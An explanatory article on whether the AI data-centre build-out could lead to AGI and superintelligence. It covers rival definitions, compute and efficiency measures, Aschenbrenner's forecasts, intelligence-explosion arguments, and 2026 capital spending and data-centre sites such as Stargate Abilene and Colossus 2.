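# Will the AI data-centre build-out lead to artificial general intelligence and superintelligence? The argument and its critics

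## What do AGI, superintelligence and the AI build-out mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) that matches or exceeds people across most or all intellectual tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, defined superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Several companies name AGI as their goal, and the technology industry now spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year on the AI build-out, the expansion of data centres, chip supply and power plants for AI. Whether the build-out leads to AGI, and AGI to superintelligence, depends partly on technology and money and partly on definitions, because people often use the same term for different events.

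### Rival definitions

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, sets a fairly low standard for AGI, that of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Current AI systems already outdo people at many things, so the first system to meet this standard would be superhuman at many tasks. The paper's standard for artificial superintelligence (ASI) is much higher than Bostrom's. A system must outperform large, well-coordinated groups of experts in virtually every field. One example is an AI system that reliably does better than tens of thousands of specialists who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and takes perhaps a tenth of the time. A system that performs at expert level in everything, but no higher, falls between the two standards.

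Forecasting questions use yet another definition. Researchers who surveyed AI experts in 2022 asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, which they defined as the point at which unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This definition takes account of price and includes physical work.

An AI system that did the desk work of an average adult in most fields, but cost twice the adult's wage and could not lay bricks, would be an AGI by the DeepMind definition and fall far short of the survey's threshold. One that far outclassed every living scientist, lawyer and novelist, but could not replace an entire research field, would meet Bostrom's definition but not DeepMind's. A forecaster can therefore consistently expect "AGI" in 2030 on one definition and in 2050 on another, and two forecasters who give those dates may only be using different definitions.

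### How developers make and run a model

An AI model of the current kind consists of a very large collection of numbers, its parameters, and a program that combines them with an input (a question, say) to compute an output (the next word of an answer). Developers do not choose the numbers by hand. In a training run, the computer feeds the model text or other data, measures how far each output lies from the right one, adjusts the parameters slightly and repeats this an enormous number of times. In later stages the model attempts problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics or programming tasks, and the training reinforces whatever worked. A large training run can take three months or more, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

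Nearly all of this is multiplication and addition, and much of it can happen in parallel. Developers therefore use specialised chips that carry out thousands of operations at once. A data centre houses the chips in racks, links them through a fast network so that many can work on one model, and supplies them with electricity and cooling. An AI rack draws around 60 kilowatts, compared with about 10 for a rack in an ordinary data centre.

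Compute is the field's word for computing power, and it has three uses. Training compute goes into the final run that produces a model. Experimental compute goes into research, where developers test new methods in smaller runs before risking a full training run on them. Inference compute runs the finished model each time it answers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats these as separate inputs to AI progress and notes that AI developers often give a large part of their compute to experiments. More training compute gives a developer a more capable model, more experimental compute lets it test more ideas, and more inference compute lets it run more copies of the model or have each copy reason for longer. Developers also use inference compute when their own models write their code or run their experiments, so a data centre can supply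 research labour as well as serve customers.

The basic unit of compute is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. A person with a pocket calculator can do perhaps one a second. A leading AI chip does on the order of 10¹⁵ (a thousand trillion) a second, so the person would need about 32 million years to match one second of its work. Including its share of cooling and other equipment, the chip draws roughly one to two kilowatts, about as much as a hairdryer. A megawatt is a thousand kilowatts, enough for around 800 American homes, and a gigawatt is a thousand megawatts, the output of a large nuclear reactor.

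These units can be roughly converted into one another. A one-gigawatt site has room for between half a million and a million chips. A developer that runs 100,000 chips for three months at a third of their top speed uses about 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Announcements of new data centres usually give the power but not the FLOP, which depends on how long the chips run and for what purpose.

### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

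Chips are only part of the story, because developers also find ways to get the same result from fewer operations. Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute that a given level of capability requires: if a new method needs a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled. One simple measure they offer is the training it takes to predict text as well as GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. By 2026 better algorithms had cut that 700-fold. (Genewein and colleagues express the same idea the other way up, as the compute needed, so that progress appears as a falling number.)

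Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Suppose a laboratory trains its next model for the same length of time as its last one but on four times as many chips, and has meanwhile tripled the efficiency of its algorithms. Effective compute has then grown by a factor of 4 × 3 = 12. The new model should be about as good as one trained with the old algorithms on twelve times as many chips as the last model.

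It need not be twelve times as capable. How much a given increase in compute improves capability is an empirical question. The multiplication is also a simplification, since some improvements help much more at large scale than at small. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which yields large gains when training compute is high and fairly small ones when it is low. A figure such as "three times as efficient" therefore applies to a particular scale. Chan and colleagues also distinguish training efficiency from inference efficiency, which concerns the compute needed to run a model of a given ability. Gains in training efficiency let a developer train a better model on the same chips, while gains in inference efficiency let it run more copies of a model it already has.

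Genewein and colleagues use the same multiplication to estimate a yearly growth rate. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computation, spending on hardware grows about 2.5 times, and algorithms improve about threefold. The product is 11.25, which they round down to ten. They stress that every factor is uncertain, and also cite an estimate of six for the algorithmic one. The build-out accounts directly for the spending factor, while the algorithmic factor comes from research that runs on the same kind of chips.

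### Two yardsticks of progress

Nobody has an agreed measure of general intelligence in machines, so arguments about the speed of progress lean heavily on two indirect ones.

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, devised the time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, defined the 50% time horizon as the time people typically take over tasks that an AI system completes half the time. METR's current suite has 228 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and each comes with written instructions and a program that checks the result. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks against the clock and averages their successful times. For 29% of the tasks it lacks a usable timing and relies on an expert's value, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of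 AI time horizons*, report. The AI system then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the human time in minutes. A higher α means a more able system, and a higher β means that success falls faster as tasks get longer. When p is one half, the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2 to the power α/β. An imaginary system with α = 6 and β = 1 has a 50% horizon of 64 minutes and a 27% chance of success on a task twice as long. Its 80% horizon, which is more relevant to anyone who needs reliable work, is only about 25 minutes.

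A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the system works alone. On tasks they complete, AI agents are typically several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The system's chance of success also varies from one two-hour task to another, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest.

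The larger omissions concern the kind of work tested. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) names the restriction to software and research tasks as an important limitation, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. The people it times start each task without prior context, like a new hire or a freelancer, so the figures are a poor guide to the performance of someone who has known a project for years. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, which involve other people and goals that no program can score, and METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks. For these reasons, METR says an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can automate all jobs. It also calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

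The time a task takes people may be an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) mentions exceptions including simple spatial puzzles and tasks that would take people an extremely long time but AI systems very little. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data without assuming that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, and found that it barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute that the measured horizons have grown exponentially, but equal steps on METR's chart do not always represent equal gains in ability.

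The other measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI. It is built from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems with a scoring rule. Epoch AI estimates that within one to three years the leading models score near the top of a benchmark, so it can no longer be used to distinguish them. The ECI addresses this by combining 41 benchmarks into one scale with item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams.

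*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the statistical model behind the index. The method places AI models and benchmarks on the same scale, giving each AI model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty. Each benchmark also has a slope, which describes how sharply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. Benchmarks that several AI models have taken link the results together. Suppose an old model took an easy test and a medium one, and a new model took the medium test and a hard one. Their scores on the medium test show how far apart the two models are, and so how much harder the hard test is than the easy one, though neither model took both.

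Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets the scale by convention, fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet (an Anthropic model) at 130 and one setting of GPT-5 at 150, much as the freezing and boiling points of water fix the Celsius scale. Zero has no special meaning, and a score of 150 does not indicate 15% more capability than 130. The ECI covers far more kinds of task than the time horizon, but, as Nguyen and Fithian observe, its unit is harder to interpret. Epoch AI's separate versions for fields such as mathematics and software engineering show how much the result depends on which tests are included. A model can gain on the index through mathematics alone, and its overall score would not show that the gain was confined to one field.

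No score on either scale is defined as AGI. Both scales also rely largely on well-specified problems with easily scored answers, the kind developers can most easily train for. If the two rise together, that is some evidence of real progress, but weaker evidence than two independent measures would give.

### Intelligence explosion

The idea that most often connects AGI to superintelligence dates from 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", which would leave human intelligence far behind. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that this assumes the process repeats,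 with each system able to build a better successor. Cunningham and colleagues dispute that an explosion is certain. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, an explosion may not follow, even when machines do all the research.

Writers since Good have used his phrase to mean quite different things. Cunningham and colleagues use it only for the case where AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. Suppose capability doubles in a year, and each later doubling takes 80% as long as the one before. The doubling times (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 and so on) add up to five years, so the formula gives infinity at the five-year mark. If the doublings instead take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, growth still outpaces any exponential, but capability remains finite at every date because the times add up without limit. Ord argues that common models of AI progress overlook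 this intermediate kind of growth. He also doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity, since some limit would stop growth first.

Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion more loosely, and more usefully for practical purposes, as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. A burst that packed a decade of advances into one year and then faded would qualify. Their main concern is a software-driven intelligence explosion, which comes from better algorithms, code and data alone, because developers can use new software almost at once while chip factories and data centres take years to build. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses the same term for any self-sustaining acceleration in AI progress with compute and human labour held fixed, whatever speed it reaches. Chan and colleagues regard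 such acceleration as necessary for their kind of software-driven explosion. A researcher can therefore rule out an explosion as Cunningham and colleagues define it and still expect the kind Chan and colleagues describe within a few years.

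## How does the argument from data centres to superintelligence run?

The argument starts with a construction programme and ends with machines that far outclass the best human minds. Written out as premises, it has five steps:

1. The build-out will multiply the compute available for AI many times over.
2. More compute yields more capable AI.
3. Capability will rise far enough for AI systems to do the work of AI researchers.
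4. The research those systems do will carry AI well beyond human level.
5. All of this will happen within years rather than decades.

A reader can accept some of the premises and reject others. For example, someone may think that automated researchers would soon produce superintelligence, but that no amount of compute will enable present methods to produce an automated researcher. The argument needs all five premises, so it is at most as probable as the least probable one. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be about 33%.

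If one step failed, much of the argument would still hold. If money or electricity runs short and compute grows much more slowly than planned, better algorithms would still get more out of the same chips every year, so the later steps could follow after a delay. If compute grows but capability does not, the new data centres will mostly run today's kind of AI, more cheaply and in far greater quantity. Genewein and colleagues call this prospect "Cognitive Industrialization". They estimate that better chips and algorithms cut the compute cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that needs $1 billion of compute today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten, even if the best models never improved.

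If AI becomes more capable but not enough to do AI research, people will continue that research at human speed, though AI could still meet DeepMind's median-human standard for AGI. If AI systems take over the research but new ideas become too hard to find, the world gets an enormous supply of expert labour without superintelligence. If only the timing is wrong, superintelligence still arrives, but governments have decades to prepare, and the chips now going into data centres will have been scrapped by then.

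### From the bitter lesson to a dated forecast

The premise that compute yields capability owes much to Rich Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta. His essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) reviewed 70 years of AI research. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers had tried to build their own understanding of the subject into their programs. This helped at first, but as computation became cheaper, programs that relied on general methods (search and learning) overtook the handcrafted ones. Sutton called the lesson bitter because researchers had put their own expertise into the approach that was overtaken. His claim that general methods win in the long run does not imply that any particular one, such as training language models on text, will keep improving with scale.

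Leopold Aschenbrenner turned this way of thinking into a forecast with dates. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to make AI systems that are much smarter than people follow human intent, and he published his long essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, according to Rose-Hulman's slides of the same title (2024). The essay's first chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, explains his method, which he calls counting the OOMs. An OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten, and half an OOM is a factor of about three.

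Aschenbrenner measures progress in orders of magnitude. Training compute had grown by about half an order of magnitude a year for a decade and a half, and algorithmic efficiency had grown at about the same rate. He combines the two into effective compute, then adds what he calls "unhobbling", which covers techniques that let a model use abilities it already has, such as having it reason step by step before it answers or giving it a web browser. He could not put these gains on the same scale, but judged them roughly as large as the gains from compute.

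From GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4 in 2023, training compute grew 3,000-fold to 10,000-fold, or 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude. Better algorithms added one or two more, for a total of 4.5 to 6. Aschenbrenner expected another three to six orders of magnitude over the following four years, with a best guess of five, or 100,000-fold. He likened GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. He argued that a second jump of the same size would plausibly produce a system able to do an AI researcher's job by the end of 2027. He would call such a system AGI, which he defines as a system that can do basically any job a person could do remotely. This standard is well above what the median human can do, although it leaves out robotics.

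Projecting the inputs is ordinary extrapolation. The step from inputs to abilities is weaker, and it relies on comparing AI models with schoolchildren, a comparison Aschenbrenner himself called highly imperfect. Multiplying compute by the same factor again need not produce an equal gain on a human scale, and he had only one previous jump of this size as evidence.

He also saw a danger that training data would run short. Meta had trained Llama 3 on over 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), while a widely used dump of the internet holds about 30 trillion once duplicates are removed. He called the chance that progress would stall at this point "very real" but gave no figure. He guessed that developers would get past the shortage by having models learn from their own attempts. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, had learned in a similar way, first by imitating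 human games and then by playing millions against itself.

Aschenbrenner's forecast has held up well on how long models can reason. In 2024 they could reason coherently for only a few hundred tokens, which he equated to a few minutes of human thought at 100 tokens a minute. He expected fairly small changes in training to extend this greatly. According to Chan and colleagues, the best AI systems now complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, whereas in 2023 they could complete only those that take experts seconds.

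The essay also gives a reason to expect AGI either soon or much later. Companies can go from spending a million dollars on a model to spending a hundred billion or a trillion only once, and after that spending can grow little faster than the economy. By then, chips will be fully specialised for AI and most of the suitable researchers will already work in the field. Aschenbrenner therefore expected effective compute to grow by about ten orders of magnitude in the 2020s, followed by a "slow slog" after the early 2030s. On this view, even someone unsure how much compute AGI needs should give this decade a large share of the probability, because compute will grow through so much of the plausible range. The same reasoning implies that if the build-out ends without AGI, the wait could be long.

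### The cluster table and the largest data centre of 2026

A later chapter, *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, works out the hardware needed for this growth of half an order of magnitude a year. A cluster is a set of chips linked closely enough to train one model. Aschenbrenner counts chips in equivalents of the H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip when he wrote.

| Year (approx.) | H100-equivalents | Cost | Power | Comparable to |
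|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 megawatts | 10,000 average homes |
| 2024 | 100,000 | billions of dollars | 100 megawatts | 100,000 homes |
| 2026 | 1 million | tens of billions | 1 gigawatt | the Hoover Dam or a large reactor |
| 2028 | 10 million | hundreds of billions | 10 gigawatts | a small or medium-sized US state |
| 2030 | 100 million | over $1 trillion | 100 gigawatts | over 20% of US electricity production |

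The first row describes the cluster that trained GPT-4. By public estimates, it had about 25,000 older chips, equivalent in computing power to roughly 10,000 H100s. At $25,000 per H100, with chips making up about half the cost of a cluster, that comes to $500 million. Aschenbrenner assumes one kilowatt of power per H100-equivalent, less than the 1.4 kilowatts that an H100 and its share of cooling and networking needed in 2024. A cluster 10,000 times as large would cost $5 trillion at the 2022 price. His much lower figure for 2030 assumes that a dollar buys about 35% more computation each year.

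He thought a cluster costing about $100 billion or less would probably be enough for AGI. The trillion-dollar cluster in the last row would be for training and running superintelligence, or AGI if that proved harder than expected. He expected worldwide investment, across all companies and all uses of AI chips, to roughly double each year, from about $150 billion in 2024 to $500 billion in 2026 and $8 trillion in 2030.

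Aschenbrenner's table gives one gigawatt for 2026. In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest operational AI data centre, at about 946 megawatts. That is about 95 times the 10 megawatts of 2022, which means growth of 0.49 orders of magnitude a year over four years, compared with the 0.5 he assumed.

That is a close match, though only for one column of one row. Epoch AI's figure is the capacity of a whole site, which its owner can divide among training, experiments and customers, whereas the table covers training clusters. At one kilowatt each, 946 megawatts would support about 950,000 H100-equivalents, but the true number depends on which chips the site holds, since newer ones do more work per watt. The match supports only the premise that compute will multiply, and only up to now. To stay on the table's path, someone would have to operate a cluster ten times as large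 by about 2028.

### Routes from AGI to superintelligence

In Aschenbrenner's argument, AI reaches superintelligence by doing AI research itself. In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, he points out that this work is done almost entirely on a computer. Researchers read papers, think of ideas, write code to test them and interpret the results. A system that can do this needs neither a robot body nor a biology laboratory. He estimated that by 2027 the chips available to run finished models could support the equivalent of 100 million human researchers working day and night, and soon at ten or more times human speed.

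Such a workforce might make a decade of algorithmic progress, about five orders of magnitude, in a year or less. That would be another jump like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, but starting from expert level. Aschenbrenner concluded that superintelligence could follow AGI in less than a year.

He assumed that a million times more research effort would make progress only ten times faster, mainly because the automated researchers would have to share a limited stock of chips for their experiments. He regarded this as the most important obstacle, and credited the most compelling version of the objection to his friend James Bradbury. Bradbury asked why, if extra researchers speed up progress so much, the tens of thousands of academics already working on machine learning contribute so little to progress at the leading companies. Academics generally have far fewer chips than those companies, which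 suggests that chips may be the scarcer input.

Aschenbrenner replied that automated researchers would waste less compute. They could check code exhaustively before running it, choose experiments with better judgement and test ideas on small models first; the first transformer was trained on just eight chips for a few days. Colleagues at AI companies agreed with him that avoiding bugs and poorly chosen experiments could cut the compute needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten. The tenfold acceleration he predicted depends heavily on these informed guesses by a few insiders. He also conceded that the last tenth of a researcher's job might be the hardest to automate, and that people would slow down the rest of the work until then. He allowed a couple of years for this, which moved the tenfold acceleration to 2028 and superintelligence to the end of the decade.

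Genewein and colleagues put less weight on a single mechanism. They describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence, any of which could operate at the same time as the others:

- Developers keep scaling up the kind of system that reached AGI, with more compute for training and for reasoning.
- A new approach to AI replaces the present one and goes further.
- Superintelligence emerges from very large numbers of AI systems working together.
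- AI systems improve AI, and the improved systems do so again, which is Aschenbrenner's route.

The main reason to think scaling alone could lead to superintelligence is that nothing obvious would stop machines at the human level. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it grows a thousandfold in three years, while human brains stay as they are. With more compute, a model can take in information faster, hold more of it in working memory, and think for longer or along more lines at once.

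The route through collectives depends on a developer being able to copy an AI system perfectly, including everything it has learned, which is impossible with a person. A developer can therefore train one copy as a specialist and make thousands more like it overnight. The copies can also share what they learn almost directly, for example by averaging the adjustments that training makes to their parameters, whereas people have to explain things to one another in speech and writing. A large enough group might outperform a whole research field even if no single member were better than a good scientist. Each running copy needs compute, so the number of chips matters most directly on this route.

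Neither plain scaling nor a collective strictly requires AI to take over AI research. Superintelligence could therefore arrive by either route even if the third and fourth premises were false, though probably more slowly.

All four routes face obstacles. One is diminishing returns. If each equal gain in capability takes ten times as much effective compute as the last, tenfold growth in compute each year produces only steady progress, and any slowdown in that growth slows progress too. Good training data may run out, although Genewein and colleagues think models could learn instead from data they generate by acting in simulations and in the real world. More advanced systems may also need far more compute to run, so fewer copies could run at once. Finally, fast growth in finite systems usually levels off in an S-shaped curve, and nobody knows when growth in AI would start to slow.

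Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher at Cambridge, describes a less familiar obstacle. People take in and give out information very slowly compared with how much their brains process, and he argues that this forces them to form deep, abstract models of the world and of each other. Computers communicate quickly, so they don't face this pressure and may never form such abstractions. Training on human writing seems to give them at least some of our abstractions, but it is unclear whether that is enough.

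Genewein and colleagues leave open how large each obstacle is. They conclude that continued acceleration over the next few years "cannot be ruled out". This claim is much weaker than Aschenbrenner's, and it does not depend on a date for AGI.

### The workforce that existing data centres could run

Chan and colleagues offer a calculation that connects data centres to automated research in one step. They estimate that OpenAI alone has enough inference compute to generate on the order of 10¹³ tokens a day. To convert tokens into labour, they take a benchmark of AI research tasks on which models produced an average of 5 × 10⁵ tokens in runs of up to eight hours, and treat this as one researcher's working day. The number of researchers is then:

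10¹³ tokens a day ÷ (5 × 10⁵ tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10⁷

That is 20 million researchers, while the leading AI companies employ thousands. Chan and colleagues allow for their estimate of tokens per researcher-day being ten times too high or too low, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million researchers.

Aschenbrenner's 100 million falls within this range. At his rate of 100 tokens a minute, that many researchers working around the clock would produce about 1.4 × 10¹³ tokens a day, close to what Chan and colleagues attribute to OpenAI today. The two estimates differ mainly in how many tokens they assume for a day's work. Aschenbrenner's researcher produces 48,000 tokens in eight hours, less than a tenth of the number Chan and colleagues use.

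The calculation assumes that AI able to do expert research will cost no more to run than today's systems. This could easily be wrong, since developers often get better results by using larger models or letting them reason for longer. If an expert-level system cost 100 times as much to run, the central estimate would fall to 200,000 researchers, still far more than any AI company employs. At around 10,000 times today's cost, it would fall to 2,000. But running costs are also falling. If they fall fourfold each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a hundredfold difference would disappear in a little over three years.

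The total also depends on OpenAI devoting all its inference compute to research and none to customers. But even if 99% of that compute were reserved for customers, the remaining 1% would still run 200,000 researchers. A more serious problem is that tokens measure the quantity of work, not its quality. The runs behind the estimate lasted at most eight hours, while important research projects can take months. Chan and colleagues point out that extra researchers may duplicate each other's work, and that even an enormous number of mediocre researchers may not replace a single genius.

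If the estimate is even roughly right, there are already enough chips to run an automated workforce much larger than today's human one, but no AI system is good enough to do the work. More data centres would still help developers train such a system and test its ideas, but the argument does not depend on the 100-gigawatt cluster of 2030.

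## How large is the build-out, and is AGI its purpose?

The best public measure of the build-out is the capital expenditure that Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta report every quarter. This is their spending on assets that last for years, which today are mostly chips, data-centre buildings and power equipment. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that the four together spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. That was also 84% of their spending in all of 2024, which implies about $250 billion for that year. The Financial Times put their 2025 total at about $410 billion, and the companies forecast $720–740 billion for 2026.

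| Company | Spent in third quarter of 2026 | 2026 forecast in January | 2026 forecast in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | over $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |

The companies have mostly said which way their spending will go in 2027, but not by how much. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more", and Alphabet's finance chief expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks combined spending will probably reach $1 trillion. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports a Bank of America estimate of up to $1,163 billion for the largest cloud companies. Even $1 trillion would be an increase of only about 37%, down from 64% in 2025 and 78%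 in 2026.

### Why published totals differ

Some of the differences come from accounting. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays the Financial Times, gives $207 billion for the same four companies in the same quarter. Almost all of the roughly $3 billion gap is in Amazon's figure, which in Fitzgerald's version includes finance leases, long-term rentals that accountants treat much like purchases.

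The choice of year matters more. Fitzgerald lists Microsoft's $170 billion under 2026, but UDN's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* describes it in one passage as the forecast for the financial year to June 2027 and in another as the forecast for calendar year 2027. If either description is right, the usual total for 2026 combines spending from different twelve-month periods.

Totals also depend on which companies they include. The four do not include Oracle, which owns the chips at most of OpenAI's new sites, or SpaceX, which absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI. SpaceX plans to invest $88 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua.

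Not all capital expenditure is for AI, either. Of Amazon's $78.7 billion, $51.1 billion went to its cloud division, AWS, and the rest to its other businesses, such as retail and delivery. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives a narrower measure, putting investment in data centres, computing hardware and networking at 1.4% of US economic output in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7% earlier.

Renting complicates the count further. Meta owns only a fifth of two large projects in Louisiana and Texas and will lease the finished buildings from 2028 and 2029, so other companies record most of the construction cost. OpenAI also rents most of its compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Adding OpenAI's spending commitments to the capital expenditure of the companies it rents from counts many of the same chips twice.

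### Chips and sites

Dollars are an inconsistent measure of computing power because chips improve and prices change. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. Epoch AI also estimates that the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled that year, so about two thirds of it was less than a year old.

Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it grew about sixfold. Signs of a further slowdown since 2024 are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips appears in its sales.

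Counting chips rather than computing power would give a lower growth rate. Broadcom supplies Google with TPUs, Google's own AI chips. Its shipments rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips, but Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that their computing power rose by 100%, to 2 million H100-equivalents. The third-quarter shipments added a tenth as much computing power as all the AI chips sold worldwide up to the end of 2025.

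The largest sites now draw more than a gigawatt. Epoch AI ranks them by IT power, the power drawn by computing hardware, excluding cooling and other overheads. The list of users comes from its June 2026 data.

| Site | Chip owner | Main users | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceX | SpaceX, Anthropic | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
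| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |

Abilene uses a fifth less electricity than New Carlisle but has a quarter more computing capacity, because its chips do more work per watt. For the same reason, the record for computing capacity at a single site has grown faster than the record for electricity use since mid-2024, doubling every seven months rather than every ten.

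Epoch AI estimates all these numbers from satellite images, permits, company statements and the size of the cooling equipment. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* states that about 80% of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The order of the top two sites is therefore uncertain, and in early November Epoch AI still ranked New Carlisle ahead of Colossus 2, which it put at 946 megawatts. The word "operational" is also ambiguous. Skidmore (2026), in *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX’s 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center*, notes that Musk claims more than a gigawatt of computing capacity around Memphis, but that some of the installed chips may not have electricity yet.

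The 99 sites in Epoch AI's database have a combined IT power of 15.7 gigawatts, or 20.4 gigawatts with cooling and other overheads, almost twice New York City's peak demand. In September, when the database had 86 sites, Epoch AI estimated that it covered 44% of the world's AI compute. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, one of the larger sites to come, should reach 2.263 gigawatts in 2028, less than a quarter of the 10 gigawatts that Aschenbrenner's table gives for a single cluster that year.

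### Stargate, from announcement to buildings

On 21 January 2025 President Donald Trump announced Stargate at the White House with the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank. The joint venture planned to spend $100 billion at first and up to $500 billion by 2029 on AI infrastructure in the United States, with a target of 10 gigawatts of capacity. SoftBank was responsible for finances and OpenAI for operations. In August 2025 Bloomberg reported that the venture had not yet raised money towards the $500 billion.

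Construction was nevertheless well under way, because the flagship site in Abilene, Texas, is older than the venture. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* reports that workers began clearing the land in mid-2024 and that the first of eight identical buildings, with 103 megawatts of capacity, was running about 16 months later, by late September 2025. The second followed in December and two more around May 2026. On 10 September 2026, Oracle told investors that it had delivered six buildings, totalling 618 megawatts.

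Epoch AI estimates that the last two buildings started up around 1 November, which would complete the site at 824 megawatts and a cost of $31.2 billion. Oracle had given no date for them. Epoch AI based its estimate on satellite images, in which the eighth building looked in March much as the third had looked seven months before it opened.

Abilene is the only one of the seven US Stargate sites known to be running. Together, the seven should exceed 9 gigawatts, including cooling, by 2029. That is enough to power as many H100-equivalents as existed worldwide at the end of 2025. Abilene accounts for about 1.2 gigawatts of that, or roughly an eighth. Its cost is about 6% of the promised $500 billion, which excludes what the partners have already spent on the other sites.

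Those sites vary in size, progress and purpose. In Shackelford County, Texas, the developer Vantage is building a campus that Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* expects to cost $53 billion. No computing hardware there had power in July 2026, but construction was well advanced by October. In November the state permitted a 2,582-megawatt gas plant for the campus, according to Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*. The New Mexico site is planned to be even larger, but in early 2026 satellite images showed only foundations there, as they did in Michigan and Wisconsin. The site in Lordstown, Ohio, is mainly a server factory, and the town has since banned future data centres.

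OpenAI had planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts, but by April 2026 it had decided to put that capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft took up the adjacent 900-megawatt project. Abroad, a Stargate site is under construction in the United Arab Emirates, while a project in Argentina had not gone beyond a letter of intent by May 2026.

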